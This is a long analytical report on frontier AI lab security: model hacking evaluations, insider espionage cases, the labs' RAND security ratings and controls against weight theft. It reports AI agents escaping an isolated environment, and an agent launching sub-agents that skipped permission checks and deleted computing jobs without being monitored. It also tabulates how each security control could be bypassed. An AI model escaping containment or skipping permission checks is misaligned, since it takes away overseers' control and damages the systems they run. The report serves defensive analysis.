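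Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not pay $168 and repeat the result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular that included real software and hardware, found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol but no success on its hardest set of challenges.

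Safeguards will matter less if models this capable are released with open weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. The institute found in July that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in 2027, although the institute warned that it could not tell whether open models would match the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

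At this low price, a lab can no longer assume that only well-funded attackers will search its whole network for a way in. An amateur with $168 and a hacking model still lacks a state's spies and its taps on communication lines.

### Defenders have the same models

Defenders can also use these models to search their own networks. They have full access to the code and settings, and can fix weaknesses before an attacker arrives. The institute has used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to attack its research systems regularly, so that staff can find weaknesses before attackers do.

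Hugging Face's experience supports this up to a point. AI helped it detect the intrusion and then understand it quickly, but the agents had already taken credentials and code. After finding a flaw, defenders must still test a fix and install it everywhere, while an attacker may need only one machine they missed. The institute's test had no active defenders, so it can't show which side gains more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

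### The European Commission's planned investigations

The break-in may also lead to the first formal cases under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Anthropic received questions because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

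On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month. The decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

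*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal testing. That argument looks stronger for OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the exemption applies, the Act would be weakest for tests that a lab runs on its own network with the safeguards off, which is where these agents were most dangerous.

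## Spying by insiders: the OpenAI recording device and the Google trade-secrets case

Federal prosecutors have accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a room where the company's executives met, but he has not been convicted. A jury has convicted a Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips and computing systems. Both men had badges and logins from their employers, so neither had to break in. Neither case is known to involve model weights.

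### The recorder behind the television

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement.

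It was a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*. It had a memory card, but the data on the card was encrypted, so OpenAI's security team could not find out what it had recorded. The team had to trace the owner in other ways. Prosecutors have described this evidence against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined the company in July 2025:

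- Security cameras filmed him near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there.
- He had used a workplace software tool to look up executives, meeting rooms and calendars.
- On 5 October he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television.
- The same day he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder, which they kept. When he collected the bag, he reported a credit card, cash and two AirPods missing but didn't mention the recorder.
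- A chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to build a recorder that ran continuously, let someone listen live and encrypted its memory card. Some of the questions included the device's MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of hardware on a network.

The second recorder and the MAC address are the most damaging evidence. Few people asking a chatbot about audio recorders would know that particular address. Prosecutors may still have to prove who typed the questions, since the account was not in his name.

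OpenAI said its own AI models had helped identify him. The company told the FBI and gradually disabled his access while the investigation continued, presumably to avoid alerting him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 5 October as the date the recorder was planted. That date probably comes from a misreading of the camera footage, because OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier.

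### The charge and the fight over bail

The charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Officials said the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). To convict him on this charge, prosecutors don't have to prove that he worked for a foreign government or that the recordings contained trade secrets. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so it matters a good deal whether he belonged in those meetings.

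Most of the public argument so far has been about whether he would flee. On 19 October a magistrate judge, Alex Tse, found a "significant" risk that he would and ordered him held without bail (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). Prosecutors said the FBI arrested him days before he was to fly to Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official then paid for his family to leave. His lawyers replied that he had bought one-way tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reported that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview coming up. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his whole bond, which Tse said looked like a blank cheque.

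In November, prosecutors further alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). They also said investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, some with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. Many of the discussions might contain trade secrets, and at least one involved representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that other recordings were about customers and AI safety.

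These recordings make OpenAI's quick discovery of the device less reassuring. A recorder installed around 28 September and found two days later could hardly have captured dozens of meetings. If prosecutors are right, he probably made most of the recordings in some other way, and there is no public sign that anyone noticed at the time.

Tse nevertheless agreed on 24 November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan was to pay half the bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that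 he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that this argument wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

The next day they asked the court to put him back in custody. Their motion cites WhatsApp messages with Saudi officials and a member of the royal family about the kingdom's AI plans. In one exchange, the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100". The royal might have been recruiting a spy, or might equally have been offering an engineer a job at home. A federal judge was due to hear the motion on 3 December, the latest step in the case that KQED reports.

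Nobody has said publicly what is on the encrypted card from the conference room. It is also unknown whether Alfozan gave any recordings to anyone else. In October, before prosecutors described the uploads and the dozens of recordings, OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That may well still be true of the weights, since a microphone can't record a model, but a recording of executives talking for an hour can reveal a lot of trade secrets.

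### How Linwei Ding copied Google's chip files

The Google case has gone much further. Google hired Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its data centres' computing systems. In March 2024 the FBI arrested him, and a grand jury charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

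The files described Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and its systems built on graphics chips. They also covered the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. A rival could use this information to build better machines for training its own models, but it would not get a copy of any Google model.

The indictment describes a simple method:

1. Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes, the ordinary note-taking app on his company laptop.
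2. He converted the notes into PDFs.
3. He uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

According to the indictment, pasting the material into notes, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them helped him avoid immediate detection. Companies often use software that looks for confidential files leaving the network, which may recognise a file by its name, its label or a fingerprint of its contents. A new PDF might match none of these, and uploads from inside Google to a Google service may not have looked unusual either.

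The first indictment counted more than 500 files, and a later one more than 1,000. Its chronology is a good illustration of how little Google could see:

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Began uploading files | Nothing |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese AI company | Nothing |
| By May 2023 | Finished most of the uploads and founded his own AI company in China | Nothing |
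| November 2023 | Presented his company to investors in Beijing | Nothing |
| Early December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second personal account | Detected these uploads and questioned him |
| Late December 2023 | Resigned | Learned of the Beijing presentation, cut off his access and searched his network history |

In early December, Google had a chance to find the earlier uploads. Ding told its investigator that he had saved the newer files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted them, but he didn't mention the hundreds of others. Google found those about 19 months after the first upload, and only after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as a chief executive. It already had the network records but, as far as it knew, had no reason to go back through them.

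While Ding was in China that December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, so the entry records showed Ding at work.

### The verdict against Ding

In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, based on the same seven categories of information. Economic espionage is harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organisation acting for one, whereas the theft charge covers benefit to a private company. The prosecutors' evidence included Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote about helping China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure.

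A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, after an 11-day trial. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15.

His lawyer had argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could see them. The jury didn't accept that defence, but it's a fair criticism of Google's security, since the company had to trust all of those employees with the files.

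### Why measures built for outsiders fail

Most of the protections described so far distinguish employees from impostors. A physical security key verifies the identity of the person logging in, so it did not stop Ding, who was an authorized employee. Encryption has the same limit, because employees must be able to decrypt the files they need.

Unusual behaviour is also harder to define for an insider. An intruder who reads chip designs at three in the morning from an unknown computer stands out, but an engineer who reads them on a company laptop during the day is doing their job, and whether it is a crime depends only on what happens to the information afterwards.

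Limits on how much data can leave the network protect weights better than secrets, because weights are much larger. An hour of speech, compressed to 32 kilobits per second, takes up about 14 megabytes. A one-terabyte model is about 70,000 times as large. A recorder that stores sound on a card sends nothing over the network, so these limits can't stop it.

Departing staff are a particular problem because they often have an innocent reason to collect their work. In October 2026 OpenAI told a court that a former employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. It said he sent some of them on his last day, 2 June. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026), OpenAI learned of this only through a forensic investigation for Apple's lawsuit against it. Apple said it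 had been unable to locate any confidential OpenAI information, and the court has made no findings.

A lab can make it hard for an insider to steal weights by letting almost nobody copy them and requiring a second person to approve each copy. It can't restrict ideas this tightly without stopping research, because colleagues have to discuss a training method to use it. Insiders therefore probably threaten a lab's trade secrets more than its weights.

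### False applicants

A spy can also try to get hired. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned investors about job applicants who use false identities. Such filings list possible risks, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic hired an applicant like that.

In July 2024 KnowBe4, a firm that trains people to recognise phishing, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant used an AI-altered photograph and the stolen identity of a real American, and got through four video interviews. A background check found nothing because the American had a clean record. KnowBe4 noticed when the new employee's laptop began loading malware, and cut the laptop off within about half an hour. It said it had lost no data.

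North Korean workers of this kind mostly want salaries, which they send home. They typically work remotely, while an accomplice in the United States keeps the company laptop at a local address so that they appear to be connecting from within the country. Someone after AI secrets could use the same trick, and would be harder to detect if they didn't install malware. Meeting new staff in person and checking that they are the people who were interviewed would stop many of them. These checks wouldn't stop someone who applied under their real name and hid only whom they were working for.

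### Vetting without suspecting everyone from one country

Labs can check applicants' histories, ask about outside jobs and money, and monitor what staff do with sensitive files. Some have hired people from intelligence agencies to help. But spies are rare, so most of the people flagged by even a good test will be innocent. For example, if five of a company's 5,000 employees are spies, monitoring that catches four of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 54 people, 50 of them innocent.

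Narrowing the search by nationality would not help much, even after two cases involving a Saudi and a Chinese national. If one in 1,000 employees from some country were a spy, ten times the rate among their colleagues, a lab that suspected everyone from that country would be wrong about 999 of every 1,000.

The US government has tried something close to this. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that came to include many cases against academics for not disclosing Chinese funding. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) found in *MIT Technology Review* that 130 of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors dropped several cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Its head of national security said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to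 prosecute, but that the programme had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

That perception can drive talent away. In *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023), a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, 61% said they had thought about leaving the United States. People who work at AI companies might answer differently, but the labs also depend on many researchers of Chinese descent. By the research group MacroPolo's count, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had in the United States. If a lab drives these researchers away, it may lose more know-how than a spy would have taken.

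Screening by nationality would also miss some of the worst spies. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence, was American. A ban on hiring people from certain countries would often be illegal, since US law restricts discrimination by national origin and, for many immigrants, by citizenship.

Worrying about Chinese or Saudi spying is not in itself racist, although Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's personnel department told him it was. Governments do put pressure on their citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home, and a lab that refuses to discuss this leaves those employees to deal with it alone. It would do better to give them someone they can tell in confidence without risking their jobs. It can also base its monitoring rules on what each person has access to. Google could have caught Ding earlier by checking everyone with the same access for large uploads to personal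 accounts, undeclared second jobs, and badges used in one country while their owners were in another.

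## How well the leading labs protect their weights today

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs, but not a capable state. The newspaper's sources were two unnamed people who knew the results. Reuters said it could not verify the story, in a report reprinted in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

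Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House's National Security Council and has studied both labs' defences, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered that far too low to stop China, and said "we have been warning about this for years", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on security didn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as quoted by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

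In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which draws on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asks governments to require frontier model developers to secure the systems they control. That requirement would be vague unless it specified which attackers the systems must withstand.

### What an outside rating can show

Anthropic disputed the article's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a serious limitation. Outsiders can read a company's policies, talk to current and former staff, study past incidents and probe internet-facing systems, but they can't count the copies of the weights, see which accounts can read them, or test whether anyone would notice a terabyte of data being smuggled out.

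A reviewer might rate a company too low because it keeps some of its defences secret, or too high because its staff ignore its written policies. Even the company can be wrong about its own defences. OpenAI, for example, had validated the isolated environment that its agents escaped from in July.

The reviews are not public, so outsiders can't check which measures the companies were missing. RAND expected competent reviewers might differ by a level. An error of that size could mean a lab is at level 4, but not level 5. A lab at level 4 would probably stop most of a leading state's standard operations.

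Earlier estimates were similar. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from 2024, put most labs at level 2 or 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos incident of April 2026, put the frontier companies at roughly level 3. If these estimates and the reviews are all correct, the labs have gained at most about one level in more than two years. But the estimates and reviews are not independent, because outsiders mostly work from the same public information.

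On the day the article appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems to check models' capabilities and safety measures. Such access would also settle most of the argument over the ratings.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves "out of scope"

Anthropic's objection to RAND's method doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because the company had admitted much the same thing in August. According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current protections. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers, and that it was investing heavily to change that.

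A security blog's commentary on that document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the attackers that the protections are meant to stop: cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders as well as criminal gangs. Anthropic leaves out sophisticated insiders, which arguably puts it slightly below level 3, close to what the reviews reportedly found.

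Anthropic also lists ten controls that protect its weights. All of them are sensible, and all have limits:

| Control | What it does | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Cap how fast data can leave the network | A slow transfer, or theft of a key to an encrypted copy |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second person to approve access to the weights | Two insiders working together, or an attacker with both their accounts |
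| Program allowlist | Lets machines run only approved software | A flaw in an approved program |
| Hardware security keys | Require a physical key at login | A stolen login token |
| Device authorisation | Admits only known computers | Malware on a known computer |
| Storage restrictions | Limit where in the cloud files may be kept | Theft from a permitted location |
| Hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | Make stolen access expire quickly | An attacker who acts within the hour |
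| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in one part of the network | An account that can reach several parts |
| Central monitoring | Looks for unusual activity | Theft that resembles normal work |
| Network source rules | Reject powerful commands from unapproved locations | An attacker using an approved location |

An attacker would have to get past several of these at once, so a weakness in one doesn't by itself expose the weights. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed the caveats from the public version, without identifying which six. It has a good reason not to publish a list of its weak points, but readers can't tell whether two-party approval, for example, applies to everyone who could reach the weights or has important exceptions.

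Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some of which have better security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as a lab makes its models harder to misuse or distil through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make another model substantially better at certain high-risk tasks. It called its defences against such attacks "not yet highly robust".

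One incident in the document shows that a lab may see little of what its own AI agents do. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem because the jobs were gone. Its monitoring had not covered the agents, so it could not confirm its theory that the deletion was accidental. There is no sign that the agents touched any weights. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or everything that happens on sensitive clusters.

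The document also contains the closest thing to published findings on what appears to be the Mythos incident of April. Anthropic says that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key, whereas Bloomberg's source said they were sharing access that one of them already had. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, but by then the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic said nobody had taken weights.

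### What the companies have promised

Most leading developers publish a safety policy that describes the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 that covered the security of weights. Their promises varied a good deal. These are the versions that five companies published in 2025, some of which they may have revised since:

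| Company and date | Attackers it aimed to stop | When this applied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and some insiders | Models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons; first applied to Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None named; it listed security controls | Models with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking |
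| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those covered by RAND's level 2, 3 or 4 | Level 2 for serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, 3 for greatly speeding up AI research, 4 for automating it |
| Meta, February 2025 | None named | Models it judged to pose "high" or "critical" risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | No specific capability |

None of the five promised to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. Google DeepMind went furthest, but it presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field. It argued that one company's security helps much less if competitors leave similar models exposed. This is true, since a thief can choose the easiest target, but the argument also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

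Anthropic and OpenAI both anticipated in their policies that outsiders would test their security. Neither policy required the company to publish the results, so a customer or government would still have to take the company's word for them.

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but it lets them decide which attackers to guard against. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. A company could meet that minimum without being able to stop a state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that part of the code, while Meta refused to sign any of it.

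Anthropic has weakened its promises over time. Its first policy, in 2023, set the goal that even states should not be able to steal the weights of the next generation of dangerous models "without significant expense". By the time Claude Opus 4 reached that category in May 2025, the policy no longer required protection against states that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company also narrowed the range of insiders the new protections had to stop, eight days before it announced them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy again to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its earlier promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

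The changes made the policy more accurate about what Anthropic could achieve, but they also mean that Anthropic met its security standard partly by lowering it. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final policy and published one that August.

### Former spies, turnstiles and closed buildings

The labs have been hiring people who know how states spy. OpenAI recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board. Constantin reports that Anthropic has hired from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council in 2025, whose members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice a deputy director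 of the CIA.

Labs are also restricting access within their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates its private meeting rooms from those that visitors can use. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Physical barriers like these mainly protect conversations, documents and unlocked computers. They do less for weights, which are usually stored in data centres far from the office. The barriers' value also depends on how strictly a company enforces them. The recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room turned up more than a year after Mahairas arrived, but staff found it within days, so the incident is not good evidence that the hiring failed.

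Advisory councils are harder to assess. Former officials can tell a company how a foreign service recruits people, and they may know whom to call in Washington during an attack, but they can't share classified warnings unless the government allows it. Rosen therefore wants the government to give AI companies threat assessments and specialist help directly.

### Undisclosed findings about cryptography

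News from the same week gave a new reason to care about the ratings. On 2 December the NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement with other US officials, it added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Three days later, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

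Mehta describes this as software that can break certain encryption standards, a stronger claim than the companies made in their statement. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use.

A spy could try to steal the cryptographic findings themselves. A mathematical method might fill only a few pages, so a company's rating for weight security wouldn't necessarily reflect how well it protects such a method. In October, Cathedral's researchers reached messages on Anthropic's Slack, the workplace chat service. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest hack of the period and noted that OpenAI also relies on Slack. Nobody has suggested that the findings were on Slack.

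The other way is to steal a model that can find such weaknesses. Two companies separately reached results of this kind, which suggests that the results were not luck. Someone with a stolen copy and enough computing power might be able to repeat the work, then look for weaknesses that the labs had missed. A state with a good enough model of its own could do this without stealing one, so better lab security can only delay it.

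Even a delay would help, because companies and governments need time to switch to newer encryption. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the two labs, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible. But switching can't protect messages that spies have already recorded. Intelligence services collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it years later, a practice that ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) calls "harvest now, decrypt later". They could do the same with encrypted weights that a lab sends between data centres, although a model that takes years to decrypt would probably be out of date by then.

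The attackers may also be getting better. On the day the ratings appeared, *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of getting into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The hackers reportedly used an AI tool called Artex, which automates attacks so that its users can hit many organisations in quick succession. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has denied such accusations before. If the report is true, agencies with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI lab failed to keep these hackers out.

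### No known theft, and why that proves little

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone breaking into a frontier lab and stealing its weights. The nearest cases are the Meta and Mistral leaks of 2023 and 2024, which RAND counted as permanent losses. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents described so far is known to have involved stolen weights.

This is fairly good evidence about criminals and hobbyists, who tend to reveal what they have taken. Extortion groups announce their thefts, and whoever leaked Meta's model put it online for others to download. If a gang had stolen the weights of a leading model, it would probably have tried to sell them or shown them off by now.

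A state that steals a lab's weights has every reason to keep quiet. The original weights stay in place, so the lab has no missing file to notice, and it can't see anyone using the copy. *The AI in APT* (Sarah A, 2026) compares this to Britain reading German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine during the Second World War, while German commanders went on trusting the machine. Britain kept that secret for nearly thirty years after the war.

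Suppose, for illustration, you thought there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen a leading model. If the public would hear about such a theft 80% of the time, the lack of news should lower your estimate to about 8%. If the public would hear about it 10% of the time, your estimate should fall only to about 28%. The experts RAND interviewed thought most state attacks never become public, so the second calculation is probably closer to the truth.

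A lab might not know that its weights had been stolen. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. A lab that did discover a theft might have no duty to announce it, especially if it is privately owned, as OpenAI still is.

A lab might eventually discover a theft if a rival released a suspiciously similar model. Even then, investigators would have to rule out distillation, which can also make one model resemble another. A state that wanted the weights for hacking or codebreaking would not need to release anything.

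## What it takes to stop a state from stealing weights

A capable state will probably get into a lab's network eventually. It has a stock of zero-days, it can recruit or threaten employees, and it can wait for years. RAND therefore assumes in its recommendations for security levels 3, 4 and 5 that the attacker already has some undetected access. The recommendations are meant to make it hard to reach the weights from there and to copy a terabyte of data out of the network.

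RAND also asks for several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing and the failures were independent, two layers would both fail one time in 100, four layers one time in 10,000, and eight layers one time in 100 million. Real layers tend to share things, such as a brand of chip or an administrator's account, so they are much more likely to fail together. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

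| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100, at least ten with experience of state hackers | Also a dedicated group searching for zero-days |
| Getting to the servers | Two locked doors or guarded checkpoints | Nobody can get in alone or in a pair without further approval; no phones | Several armed guards; nobody works alone |
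| Hardware | From suppliers with a good security record | Audited code in every device | Made in-house or recommended by highly reliable sources |

### Fewer copies and fewer people

A lab can't protect copies of its weights that it doesn't know about. At level 2, researchers may still copy the weights to another server, as long as the lab tracks and protects every copy. From level 3 up, the lab keeps the weights in a few central places, and researchers can't make their own copies. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through an interface that limits what comes out. Up to 50 people could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. No outside company would have any access.

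Reducing the number of people with access gives a spy fewer people to recruit. If each person poses the one-in-a-thousand risk assumed earlier for Mythos testers, the chance of at least one betrayal falls from 63% with 1,000 people to 2% with 20.

Access limits fail if they don't cover every person and system that can reach the weights. Administrators and backup systems can often reach files that no researcher can. Long training runs also save portable copies of the unfinished model at intervals, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a crash. Existing data-centre standards don't protect these checkpoints well enough, according to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

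### Login keys and second approvals

A thief who copies a login token can bypass a physical login key. To reduce this risk, RAND recommends requiring the key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since the last check. An attacker who controls the employee's computer can still act within that minute.

Two-person approval guards against people with authorized access. At level 3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Each full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights takes effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

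Systems that require two people to approve an action often have an emergency override, which an attacker can also use, and busy people approve requests without reading them. In their draft standard for security level 5, Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography where possible. The lab can split a key between two custodians so that neither part works alone. This stops one dishonest custodian, but not two who conspire or an attacker who has hacked the computer on which they combine the parts.

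### Interfaces that never hand over the file

Most people who work with a model can do their jobs without access to the file that contains its weights. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers adapting a model can use one function that runs data through it and another that passes corrections back. At level 3, RAND would allow staff to use the weights only through interfaces like these, through a server that limits total output, or in a room with no network connection and no way to bring storage devices in or out.

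Designing a safe interface is hard. Even if a function returns only one weight per call, an attacker can call it a trillion times. Letting users choose how the system scores the model's errors is also risky, because an engineer could choose a scoring rule that reveals the weights bit by bit.

At level 4 the lab stops relying on ordinary software at this boundary, because a state is likely to have a zero-day for it. Requests go through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. This leaves far less for an attacker to exploit, but the lab has to redesign or reconfigure the hardware when researchers want to do something new.

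### How fast a terabyte can leave

How much an egress limit helps depends on the speed it allows. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief can send one terabyte in about 13 minutes, which gives the security team little time to react. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days.

RAND proposes much tighter limits for some systems:

| Speed or limit | What it covers | Time to send one terabyte |
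|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | A fast network connection | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | A slow one | 93 days |
| 400 KB an hour (an example for level 3) | One server where researchers run their own code | 285 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (level 4) | All network connections out of the protected area | 20 years |
| 50 GB a month (level 5) | Everything that leaves an isolated network, after several people have approved it | 20 months |

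Level 5 has the loosest limit of the three for a model this small, but people have to review whatever goes out. That limit would be much tighter for a 20-terabyte model.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still work reasonably well with each weight rounded to four bits, which halves the size of a model that uses one byte per weight. Part of a model may also be dangerous on its own. A quarter of the rounded version would be 125 GB, which would take less than 12 days to transfer at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size.

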